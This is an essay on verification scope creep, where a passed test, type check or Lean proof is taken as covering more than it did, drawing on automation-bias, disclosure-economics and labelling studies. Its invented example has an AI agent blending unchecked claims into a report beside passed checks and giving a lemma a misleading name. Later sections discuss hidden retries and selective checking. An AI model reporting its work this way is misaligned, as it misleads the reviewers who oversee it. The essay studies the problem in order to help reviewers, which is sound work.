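# When reviewers take a passed check as approval of more than it covered

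## What a passed check covers and how its meaning gets stretched

Engineers and mathematicians rely on checks for much of their reviewing. A check is a procedure with a fixed pass condition, such as a test suite, a type checker, a proof checker or an audit. A pass establishes something definite and usually narrow, but people often read it as support for claims outside what the check established. This error is called verification scope creep.

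Reviewers are more tempted to treat a passed check as approval of more than it covered as they read less of the work themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) begins with a familiar situation in which an AI agent has finished changing a codebase, the tests pass, and a reviewer is looking at a short list of the edited lines. The available record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

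An invented case makes the parts easier to tell apart. A company asks an AI agent to carry out a database migration, which here means moving customer records out of two old databases and into a new one. The agent finishes and files a report for a human reviewer, with four results at the top:

- the configuration file is valid against its schema;
- the interface between the migration code and the rest of the application type-checks;
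- all 212 tests pass;
- a proof checker has accepted a lemma named `merge_preserves_data`, about the function that merges the two lists of customers.

Below these, the agent states in the same confident tone that no data is lost, the change is secure, and performance is unaffected. No check covered any of these statements. They are surrounding claims, meaning unchecked statements that appear alongside checked items. The line between what the checks covered and what the reader has to take on trust is the verification boundary, and the agent's report doesn't mark it.

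### The scope of each check

A schema specifies which fields a piece of data must have and what kind of value each must hold. JSON Schema is a widely used language for writing schemas, and its guide warns that a schema can't express some relationships between data elements, so a complex format will probably need a second check on meaning. If the configuration file gives a start time and an end time for the migration, the schema can require both times to be well-formed, but the file will still pass if the end time falls before the start time.

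A type check compares the kinds of values a function accepts and returns with how other code uses the function, usually before the program runs. It catches a date passed to a function that takes a number, but it doesn't catch an incorrect number.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, because the possible inputs far outnumber those anyone could test.

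A formal proof derives a proposition from definitions and axioms in steps small enough for a computer to check. The agent in the example used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Lean's editor puts a pair of blue ticks beside a proved theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, the ticks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of that particular statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared in the file and its imports.

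In all four cases, a pass establishes that a stated object has a stated property under stated assumptions. The object, property and assumptions together make up the check's scope.

| Check | Property | Object | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Required fields are present and hold permitted kinds of value | The configuration file | The schema lists the right fields; the company deploys this same file |
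| Type check | Calls pass and return values of the declared types | The interface | Data arriving from outside at run time fits the declared types |
| 212 tests | Output equals expected output on 212 chosen inputs | The copying and merging code, at one revision | The expected outputs are right; the test database behaves like the real one |
| Proved lemma | Every customer number in either list occurs exactly once in the merged list | The merge function as defined in Lean | Neither list repeats a customer number; the Lean definition matches the code that will run |

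The lemma's formal statement, the exact proposition that the kernel accepted, needs a little notation. Let A and B be the two lists of records, and let K(L) be the list of customer numbers in a list L. Then:

*If K(A) has no repeats and K(B) has no repeats, every number k in K(A) or K(B) occurs exactly once in K(merge(A, B)).*

The statement includes the condition about repeats, so a careful reader can find it. It doesn't cover whether the Lean definition of the merge function matches the production code, which is in another language. A check also relies on a trusted base, which is the compilers, runtimes, axioms and tools it assumes to be correct.

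### Four ways of stretching a pass

A reader can read more into a passed check than it covered by changing the property checked, the object it was checked on or the assumptions it relied on, or by restating the formal statement loosely in ordinary words.

One way to stretch a passed check is to apply it to a property it didn't test. The reviewer sees 212 passing tests and stops worrying about speed, but the tests compared the code's outputs with expected outputs and didn't time it. If the agent forgot to build an index on the new customer table, a lookup that used to take milliseconds might take seconds, and the tests would still pass as long as it returned the right customer. The word "verified" can be stretched in the same way. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick discusses seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and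 warns its users about other products described as "verified". The word may mean that an analysis tool ruled out division by zero in one product, whereas for seL4 it means that all possible behaviours of the code conform to a specification.

Reviewers can also extend a pass from one part of an object to another. In the example, the type checker covered the interface. The script that copies the rows consists of database commands stored as text, which a type checker ordinarily treats as strings of characters. A reviewer who concludes that the script cannot put a date in a number column is applying the checked property to code that the checker never analysed. Andronick lists two similar inferences among seL4's users. Some download seL4 and conclude that they have a verified kernel, although the proofs cover only certain configurations. Others build on a verified configuration and conclude that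 their whole system keeps its components isolated, although that depends on how they designed and initialised the system. Researchers have found real faults in verified libraries, in parts that the proofs did not cover.

The step from the formal statement to the claim in words is harder to notice, because the two can look like translations of each other. "No data is lost" appears a few lines below a proved lemma named `merge_preserves_data`, but the lemma covers only customer numbers. A merge function that kept every customer number and blanked every address would satisfy it, and so would one that replaced each customer's current phone number with an old one. The agent chose the lemma's name, and the kernel does not check whether a name fits. As an extreme case, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that it is easy to write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`,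 after the famous statement about prime numbers, when it is really a different proposition. A proof would then establish only that other proposition.

Finally, a reader can overlook the condition in the lemma. Suppose one of the old databases holds forty customer numbers twice. The lemma is still true and its proof still valid, but this company's data doesn't meet the condition, so the conclusion does not follow. Writing the assumptions out helps guard against this, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example. It lists about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version that the proof assumes are correct, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak holds only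 for the channels in the model, which excludes leaks through timing. The Foundation advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions, which are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof checker is.

In practice, these stretches happen together. To conclude from the lemma that "no data is lost", the reviewer has to extend it from the merge function to the whole migration, from customer numbers to every field of every record, and from lists without repeats to the company's actual lists. More work can close each of these gaps, and scope creep means drawing the broader conclusion without doing that work. For example, a query that counts repeated customer numbers takes about a minute, and if it finds none, the lemma's condition that the lists have no repeats is met.

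### Faulty checks and checks that never ran

Two other errors leave a reviewer in much the same place, trusting something false beside a green mark, and they call for different repairs.

One mistake is to trust a faulty check. If the routine that compares outputs in the 212 tests skips any row it cannot read, a test can pass without meeting its own pass condition, and the pass then doesn't establish even the narrow claim in the table. Faulty checks often give erratic results. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2 percent of their automated builds on unchanged code and about two thirds of those builds gave a different outcome. Developers presumably rerun the builds they already suspect, so the rate for all builds must be far lower, but a result can clearly depend on the system running the check instead of the code.

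The other error is to trust a check that nobody ran, or that somebody ran on something else. A test run on last week's revision can produce a real pass, but only for that revision. Jarmak separates whether a check ran on this artifact from whether it can tell good work from bad. Jarmak also holds that an agent's own statement that it has finished should never count as grounds for acceptance.

Rerunning the checks on the right revision, with tools known to work, fixes both errors but not scope creep. The reviewer of the migration could rerun the 212 tests many times, get correct passes every time, and still learn nothing about the speed of a customer lookup.

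### Automation bias and complacency

The closest well-studied parallel to scope creep comes from aviation psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Complacency is the habit of monitoring an automated system less often than one should.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the founding experiments, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters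 told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

Students without the aid made few errors of omission, missing an average of 0.18 of the six silent events (3 percent), while students with it missed 2.44 (41 percent). Aided students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions (65 percent) even though the instruments contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

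Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they averaged 83 correct responses, against 72 for the others. Relying on the aid helped on average but hurt their performance on the events that it got wrong. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors.

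Knowing the rule does not seem to protect people either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. On this evidence, a reviewer who could recite the scope of every check in the migration report might still approve the migration because of four green marks.

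Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of this literature, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), traces complacency and bias largely to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Both experts and novices do this, whether alone or in teams. A second experiment in Skitka's report fits that account. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" printed beside each instruction reduced errors. Training that described the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

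Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, applies the idea to code review. Programmers have to understand the code to write a change themselves. When an AI system writes the change and the automated tests pass, nothing tests whether the reviewer has understood it. Spinellis expects reviewers to make errors of commission, such as accepting a duplicated routine, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a missing error handler.

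Reviewers probably withdraw their attention in the same way when they see a green mark. A reviewer who sees the passes and never opens the copying script is doing roughly what the students did when they relied on the aid to watch the gauges. The events that the aid failed to report are the better match, since the aid gave no false information there and the students assumed that no alert meant no problem. But the aid was supposed to report those events and malfunctioned, whereas a test suite that doesn't measure speed is working as designed.

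The commission errors are much less comparable to misreading a passed check. Those students followed bad advice, so a perfect aid would have prevented all their errors. In the migration report, all four checks are already correct within their own scope, and making them more reliable would add no support to the claim that the change is secure. The simulator also showed infallible instruments on the same screen as the aid, whereas a reviewer who doubts that all the data survived may need hours to compare records. That might make reviewers rely more on the passes, or it might remind them that nobody has compared the records. The flight experiments don't show which, and neither the 41 percent nor the 65 percent estimates how often reviewers read too much into a correct pass.

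## How much a passed check should change belief in the claims around it

A reviewer may be right to trust the rest of a report slightly more after seeing a passed check. The same author wrote the checked lemma and the unchecked claims below it, and an author who took care over one probably took care over the others. That care makes the lemma more likely to pass and the other claims more likely to be true, so a pass is some evidence for claims the check didn't cover. Invented figures give an idea of how much.

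### One pass from an unknown author

Suppose half of all authors are careful. A careful author's lemma passes the proof checker with probability 0.95, and a surrounding claim by the same author is true with probability 0.9. For careless authors the figures are 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose also that the pass bears on the surrounding claim only through the author's care. Before seeing any result, the reader should believe the surrounding claim with probability

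0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Out of 1,000 authors, 475 careful ones and 250 careless ones pass. The share of careful authors among those who pass is 475/725, or about 0.655, so belief in the surrounding claim becomes

0.655 × 0.9 + 0.345 × 0.4 ≈ 0.73.

The pass raises the reader's belief in the surrounding claims by about eight percentage points. A failure would have changed it much more, lowering it to 45 percent, because only 25 of the 275 authors who fail are careful. A pass is weaker evidence because most authors pass.

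However many passes the reader sees, evidence that the author is careful can't raise belief in the surrounding claim above 90 percent, because even careful authors are wrong about one such claim in ten. The increase also depends on how much care matters to getting the claim right. If careful and careless authors were equally likely to be right about security, a proved lemma would give the reader no reason to change their mind about security. That could easily be the case for an AI agent that is good at proving lemmas but poor at spotting security holes.

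### Retries

A pass is evidence of a careful author only because careless authors fail more often, and retries can remove that difference. An AI agent can submit many proofs to the checker and report only the one that passed. If each attempt by a careless author has an independent one-in-two chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 75 percent with two attempts and 94 percent with four. Careless authors then pass about as often as careful ones, and belief in the surrounding claim goes back to 65 percent.

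A proof that the kernel accepts on the fourth attempt establishes the lemma's formal statement as firmly as one it accepts on the first. The failed attempts undermine only what the reader could have inferred about the author from the pass. But if a test suite gives erratic results, rerunning it until it passes weakens the evidence even for the narrow claim that the tests check.

A record of the attempts would bring the information back, and it wouldn't always flatter the author. If both kinds of author try again after a failure, with the same chances as before, the figures are:

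| What the reader learns | Chance that the author is careful | Belief in a surrounding claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 65% |
| The lemma passed on the first attempt | 66% | 73% |
| The lemma passed on the second attempt | 16% | 48% |
| The lemma failed, and the author stopped | 9% | 45% |

The drop after a second attempt is so steep because careful authors in this example hardly ever fail. Even careful authors would often fail on a hard lemma, so needing a second attempt would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

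Economists have studied hidden retries as a problem of persuasion. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a sender who runs a series of private experiments and can prove each result, but can't prove that he has shown all of them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender and receiver both see a first experiment, then the sender may run more in private and show only chosen outcomes. The receiver never learns how many private experiments the sender ran. A reviewer who sees one public test run but can't see the reruns is in much the same position as this receiver.

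Watching the attempts can leave readers worse off. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) model a sender who decides what evidence to gather and can pay a third party to certify it. In their model, the receiver always does better when the gathering is hidden, and prefers certification to cost the sender something. These results depend on senders changing what they gather in response to the rules, so they bear on how to set up a review. They don't affect how much a reader should update on a pass that has already been reported.

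### When the author chooses what to check

So far the author has had only one lemma to submit. An author with several claims can choose to submit the ones whose passes will impress the reviewer. This selective checking can leave belief in the remaining claims lower than it was before any check.

Suppose a report makes 20 independent claims, each 65 percent likely to be true, so about 13 are true. The author knows which ones are true and submits eight of them to a check, which all eight pass. About five of the other 12 claims are true, so the reader should give each of those 12 a probability of 5/12, or about 42 percent. If someone had picked the eight at random and all had passed, each of the other 12 would still be 65 percent likely to be true.

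Treating those claims as independent ignores the author's care. The gap widens if we return to the earlier example, where a careful author's claims are each true with probability 0.9 and a careless author's with probability 0.4. A careful author passes eight random checks 43 percent of the time, and a careless one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Eight random passes therefore make it almost certain that the author is careful, and belief in each of the other 12 claims rises to about 90 percent.

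If the author picks which eight claims are checked, eight passes are only weak evidence that the author is careful. Nearly every careful author has at least eight true claims among the 20, but so do 58 percent of careless authors. Of the 12 unchecked claims, on average about ten are true for a careful author and about one and a half for a careless one. Weighting the two groups by their probability after the passes puts belief in an unchecked claim at 57 percent.

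The same eight passed checks can therefore justify 90 percent confidence in the rest of the report or 57 percent, and a reader can't tell which from the checks alone. An author who checks the easiest claims, with no intent to mislead, will produce a similar pattern if those claims are also more likely to be true.

### Silence as bad news

In this example the author could submit only eight claims. Without that limit, stopping at eight would look much worse, because an author with a ninth true claim would have submitted it too. In 1981, two economists worked out the consequences of this reasoning for sellers who know more than their buyers.

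Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. If buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

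Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Because he can always reveal everything, he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full facts would support. If the buyer understands how the salesman chooses what to reveal, the buyer's estimates are also right on average. Since none is too low, none can be too high, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

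If this argument held for the migration report, the agent would submit every true claim to a check and the reviewer would treat every unchecked claim as false. Treating unchecked claims that way would be far too harsh in practice, because the argument depends on conditions that reviews seldom meet.

One condition is that checking costs nothing. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, each apple is worth a dollar, and a certificate of the number costs the seller $10. Sellers with more than 20 apples will buy the certificate. Buyers will pay $10 for a box without one, the average value of a box holding zero to 20 apples. A seller with exactly 20 apples ends up with $10 either way. If the certificate costs more than $50, nobody buys it, and a box without one sells for $50, the average over all boxes. Buyers then learn nothing about a box from a missing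 certificate.

For the migration, the reviewer should be more suspicious of a missing check if it would have been easy to run. Timing a customer lookup takes the agent a few seconds, so a report that claims unchanged performance but gives no timings is worrying. A thorough security review might take a specialist weeks, so good and bad authors alike would leave it out.

Some claims cannot be checked. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with the statement that a product will make the buyer happy, which no third party can easily verify. "The change is secure" is closer to the claim about happiness. Grossman shows that when quality is too costly to describe or verify, a seller can instead guarantee against a later event that anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should then be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee.

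The reader also has to know that the author has the information. Milgrom points out that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a reviewer usually can't do. Suppose performance is unaffected in 65 percent of migrations, half of all agents time the lookups, and those that get a good figure report it. A report without timings could come from an agent that got a bad figure or from one that never timed the lookups. A reviewer who sees such a report should lower their belief that performance is unaffected from 65 percent to 48 percent, not to zero.

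The reader may also not know how costly disclosure is for the author. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that this uncertainty can lead senders to systematically disclose unfavourable news.

Finally, readers have limited time. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is selective checking again, and full disclosure is no longer possible.

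When readers don't know how many facts an author had, the author can select them more subtly than by showing only the best ones. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender's best strategy is roughly to claim a somewhat inflated state of affairs and supply a large body of real data that looks the way data would look if the claim were true. An author who admits a few failures among the passes may therefore still not have reported everything.

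### Experiments on silence and selection

Readers discount silence, but not enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple game. A sender saw a secret number and either showed it truthfully to a receiver or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. A receiver who reasoned like Grossman's buyer would have guessed the lowest possible number whenever the sender stayed silent. Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but without repeated feedback many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. Senders' stated expectations of the guesses were accurate on average, so they knew that receivers would tend to guess too high when they stayed silent.

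Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, repeated this game with 60 students at the University of Maryland, using numbers from 1 to 5 over 50 rounds without feedback, and got similar results. Receivers earned 110 points for an exact guess, 90 for a guess off by one and about 57 for a guess off by two. Senders showed a 1 only 6 percent of the time and a 2 only 29 percent, compared with 73 percent for a 3 and over 90 percent for a 4 or a 5. The hidden numbers averaged about 1.8, and receivers guessed 2.25 on average. Receivers who ignored the silence would have guessed 3, the middle of the range, so the actual guesses moved about three fifths of the way from 3 to the true average.

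In a two-number game with another 60 students, Farina and Leccese gave each sender two independent numbers and let them show both, one or neither. Senders showed just one in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those rounds the number they hid was no higher than the one they showed. Receivers' guesses about hidden numbers averaged 2.58 across the game, although the hidden numbers averaged less than 1.9. The guesses were higher than in the one-number game, even in rounds where the receiver saw one number beside a blank, which should have made the omission obvious. Senders expected receivers to notice it and guess about 1.75 for the hidden number in those rounds.

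Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the migration report, where the reviewer sees good results next to claims with no result. The two numbers were independent, so a high one was no reason to expect the other to be high. The receivers may have thought it was, or they may not have asked why one number was missing.

Experience can help. When Jin and colleagues gave players feedback, senders disclosed more over the rounds, and they came close to full disclosure when players also switched between the two roles. Reviewers probably learn more slowly, since it may be months after the migration before anyone notices a lost address, if anyone does.

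In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested the case where a sender chooses which evidence to show from a larger pool. They note that this can happen when a third party can verify only some of the sender's evidence. In their experiment, 414 students at Columbia and New York University played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and the balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate was.

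If the sender has drawn only one ball and shows an A, the urn is red with probability 0.82, and receivers' guesses also averaged 0.82. If the sender has drawn 50 balls, almost any sender can find an A to show. The correct probability would then be about 0.50 if every sender showed their best ball, but receivers guessed 0.64 on average.

Part of that gap was reasonable, because not every sender tried to mislead. Among senders who had 50 balls and could show three, about 17 percent chose not to show their best balls when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues therefore also calculated how receivers should have responded to what senders actually did. When senders showed one ball, increasing the number of draws from one to 50 should have lowered receivers' guesses by about 26 points out of 100 for equally good evidence, but it lowered them by only 17. When senders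 showed three balls, increasing the number of draws from three to 50 should have lowered guesses by 43 points, but it lowered them by only 28.

So these receivers made about two thirds of the correction they should have made. The experimenters also gave them information that a reviewer usually lacks, telling them how many balls the sender had drawn and showing them after every round what the sender had held back. A reviewer of the migration report doesn't know how many claims the agent considered checking, so I expect a smaller correction there.

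Partial information helps readers when somebody other than the author decides what to show. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose from a pool of ten AI systems to help with tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. In some conditions participants saw only the accuracy score, and they used it to avoid bad systems at high rates, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. The experimenters had fixed which score everyone would see, so a missing data-quality score was not evidence about any particular system.

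### When a pass should raise, leave or lower belief in the rest

In all these cases, a pass should raise belief in a surrounding claim if the reader was more likely to see that pass if the claim were true than if it were false. For the single lemma at the start, those probabilities are 0.81 and 0.56, a ratio of about 1.44. Multiplying the original odds of 65 to 35 by this ratio gives the 73 percent.

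The ratio is above one when careless authors often fail the check, the same care or skill goes into the surrounding claim, and the author had little say over what to check. A pass can also support a broader claim more directly, by ruling out one way it could be false. Suppose a migration can lose data only by dropping customers or by blanking fields, and that it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding each fault, independently of the other. The probability that no data is lost is then 64 percent. A proof that the migration drops no customers raises it to 80 percent, even if the reader learns nothing about the author. The lemma in the agent's report would have this effect only if its condition about repeated numbers holds and the rest of the migration also keeps every customer.

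A passed check should not change a reviewer's belief in the claims around it if nearly every author eventually passes, whether through retries or because the check is easy. Likewise, if a company blocks any change with failing tests, every report that reaches its reviewers has passing tests, so the passes can't help them tell one report from another. A pass also shouldn't change belief in a claim that depends on a skill unrelated to the check.

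Reviewers should believe the unchecked claims less if the author knew which claims would pass and chose those to check, unless the passes are also strong enough evidence of care to offset this. Their belief should fall most for claims the author could easily have checked but didn't. In the migration report, "performance is unaffected" is therefore the most suspect of the three surrounding claims, despite the 212 passing tests above it.

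## Experiments on how people read labels, seals and audited material

A reviewer who approves the migration because its checks passed may have lost track of which statements were checked, and so remember "no data is lost" as one of the results. Accounting researchers call this blending. She may instead remember the difference but stop searching, leaving the copying script unopened because four passed checks made the change look safe enough. Or she may have misread the passed check `merge_preserves_data` as meaning that every field of every record survived.

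A reviewer may approve too much because she mixes up checked and unchecked statements, stops searching, or misreads the mark. Her approval looks the same in each case, so experimenters need a different test for each. They can ask readers to sort statements into checked and unchecked, watch what readers open or turn over, or ask what the mark means. Researchers have done this with company accounts, food packages and web browsers, mostly using students or members of the public. Many newer studies ask only how much people trust an AI system that carries a label, which makes their results harder to interpret.

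### Audited accounts beside an unaudited letter

An outside auditor checks a company's annual accounts but does not vouch for the letter in which managers tell shareholders how well the company is doing. By 2000 many companies were publishing financial information on their websites. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, warned that a company's links to other sites might lead visitors to think everything there was equally reliable.

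In a 2001 experiment, Hodge asked investors to judge a firm's earnings potential from its audited accounts and an optimistic, unaudited letter from its management. Some investors read both on paper, and others read them on a website that linked the two. The website readers mistook more of the unaudited material for audited material and found it more credible. Investors who found the letter more credible judged the firm's earnings potential higher. Labels that read "AUDITED" or "NOT AUDITED" weakened these effects.

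Kelton (2006), in *Internet Financial Reporting*, reports that website readers doing the sorting task were wrong about what the auditors had covered 37 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for paper readers. The links therefore seem to have worsened a confusion that was already common.

Links may not explain all of the 15-point gap, because Hodge's two groups also differed in whether they read on a screen. Kelton therefore added a group that read on a screen without links. The participants were graduate business students, used as stand-ins for nonprofessional investors, and the company's accounts showed poor performance. Those who read on paper took the longest and judged the company's current condition most accurately. Those who used links were the fastest. Students who read on a screen without links were less accurate than the paper readers, and Kelton concludes that the links,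 if anything, gave the task some helpful structure. This experiment makes the links a less certain cause of the gap, but it doesn't overturn Hodge's finding, because it measured how well students judged the company rather than whether they remembered what the auditors had covered.

Kelton also looked for a separate process called dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. An investor can know that a cheerful letter is unaudited and still judge bad accounts less harshly because of it. Hodge's experiment couldn't isolate the letter's effect because all of his investors received it, whereas Kelton gave it to only some of the students. In the migration report, a "NOT CHECKED" label beside "performance is unaffected" would correct a reviewer who had mixed up checked and unchecked statements, but it might do little for one who knew the claim was unchecked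 and was reassured by it anyway.

A seal covering the whole website could add to the confusion. Pike and Lanis (2003), in *Hyperlinking Audited Financial Statements to Unaudited Information*, extend Hodge's account to sites carrying the logo of WebTrust, a website assurance service set up by the American and Canadian accountancy bodies. They agree with Hodge that linking audited statements to unaudited material makes the unaudited material more credible, and argue that a familiar, trusted logo may strengthen the effect. Their paper proposes hypotheses for others to test and reports no experiment.

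An earlier study of WebTrust gives their worry some support. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes Houston and Taylor's 1999 finding that the seal raised shoppers' expectations of product quality, although it concerned a site's business and security practices. An investor looking at a linked letter under a WebTrust logo could misread the seal in the same way and also make the blending error, since neither the audit nor the seal covers what the letter says.

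Some of the extra credibility in Hodge's experiment may have been warranted, because a firm that has submitted its accounts to an auditor may also be more careful about its letters, for the reasons given in the previous section. But the investors who classed the letter's contents as audited were wrong about what the auditors had done, so the sorting task is better evidence of scope creep than the credibility ratings are.

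### Stopping the search

A food package may carry a short health claim on the front and a full table of nutrients on the back or side. The claim can be true and still leave out what a shopper would want to know, as when a low-fat cereal contains a lot of sugar. In *The Impact of Health Claims on Consumer Search and Product Evaluation Outcomes* (1999), Roe, Levy and Derby used data from a US Food and Drug Administration experiment in which shoppers looked at packages with or without a claim and then evaluated the products. Those who saw a claim were more likely to look only at the front of the package, and they gave the claim more weight than the nutrient table.

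These shoppers only had to feel that they had seen enough, not believe that the claim covered sugar. Automation bias can have the same result, but here the claim was accurate and the shoppers had no automated instructions to follow.

Turning a package over takes a second or two, but reading the migration's copying script could take an afternoon, so a reviewer has a stronger reason than a shopper not to look further. A reviewer also has more to lose, since a bad choice of cereal does little harm, while whoever approves a migration that loses customers' addresses will have to answer to colleagues. The food experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

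Evidence of the same process with AI systems is weaker. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of a study of that name, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system rated their vigilance towards it at 3.67 on average, compared with 3.87 for the others. This difference is small and self-reported, whereas the food experiment recorded where shoppers looked.

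### The browser lock icon

Web browsers have displayed a small padlock beside the address since the 1990s, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. The padlock means that the browser has an encrypted and authenticated connection to the website, using a protocol called HTTPS, so other people on the network can't read or alter the data sent between the two. It doesn't mean that whoever runs the site is honest, since a criminal can set up an encrypted connection to a fake bank.

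Google redesigned the lock icon in its Chrome browser in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it. Its later research, which the company dates to 2021, found that only 11 percent of participants understood the icon's precise meaning. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports the same figure from a Google survey of 1,880 American Chrome users. When asked to tick what they thought the lock meant from a list, 70 percent chose a secure connection, 74 percent chose a secure website, and 51 percent chose that it was safe to enter data.

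The 11 percent expected only a secure connection. Another 59 percent expected a secure connection and other protections, and 30 percent expected only other protections. So most people who misread the lock knew what it covered but expected more. Ticking options from a list probably encourages people to add meanings they wouldn't have thought of themselves, but that can hardly explain why nearly nine in ten expected other protections.

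Earlier in the survey, participants had looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and said whether they would continue with an order. When the lock was present, 74 percent said they would, including 89 percent of those who mentioned the lock when explaining their assessment and 63 percent of the rest. Among participants who mentioned the lock, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it. These comparisons are between different kinds of people, so the misunderstanding may not have caused the whole difference. The 75 percent figure also suggests that knowing what the lock covers doesn't stop people from finding a shop trustworthy, although this shop may have looked trustworthy for other reasons.

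The survey also asked participants to suppose that looking at the page hadn't been enough and to click where they would go for more information. Of those who had mentioned the lock, 81 percent clicked on it, compared with 26 percent of the others. The lock led to a panel about the connection and the site's cookies, which contained little information about whether the shop would deliver the goods.

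Other participants saw the same shop without the lock, and only 50 percent of them said they would continue. With a neutral icon in its place, 53 percent said so. Real behaviour may change much less. In a laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues, which the Google researchers cite, all participants entered their passwords during simulated online banking tasks even when the lock and the "https" prefix were missing. The Google researchers also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked on phishing links, or typed passwords into fake sites, when the browser showed signs of a secure connection. These two studies suggest that people may be reassured by a lock and still fail to notice when it is missing.

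By 2023 users could also learn very little about a particular site from the lock. SlashGear's *Why Google Chrome Is Replacing Its Unnecessary Lock Icon* cites Google's figure that 97 percent of its traffic was encrypted that May. Search Engine Journal quotes a statement from Google that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections too. Organisations including the FBI were telling people that the lock did not mean a site was safe.

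*An Update on the Lock Icon*, posted on the Chromium Blog on 2 May 2023, announced that Google would replace the lock with a neutral symbol resembling two sliders, which the company calls the tune icon. The replacement came in September. Researchers writing for RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, had also found in their own study that people misread the lock, including as a sign that a website was "genuine". Google had made smaller changes first, including one planned in 2018 to drop the green word "Secure" beside the lock. That word may have made the misreading worse, because it didn't specify what was secure.

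### What people infer from a missing label

People who noticed the missing lock became suspicious of an otherwise identical shop. People can also draw conclusions about an unmarked item from the marks on the items around it, even if they read each mark correctly.

In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people believed those headlines less but believed headlines without a warning more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report the sizes of these effects on a scale from 0 to 1 in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In the first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.03 and raised belief in the others by about 0.01. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which used larger and more noticeable warnings, and the rise was again roughly a third the size of the fall.

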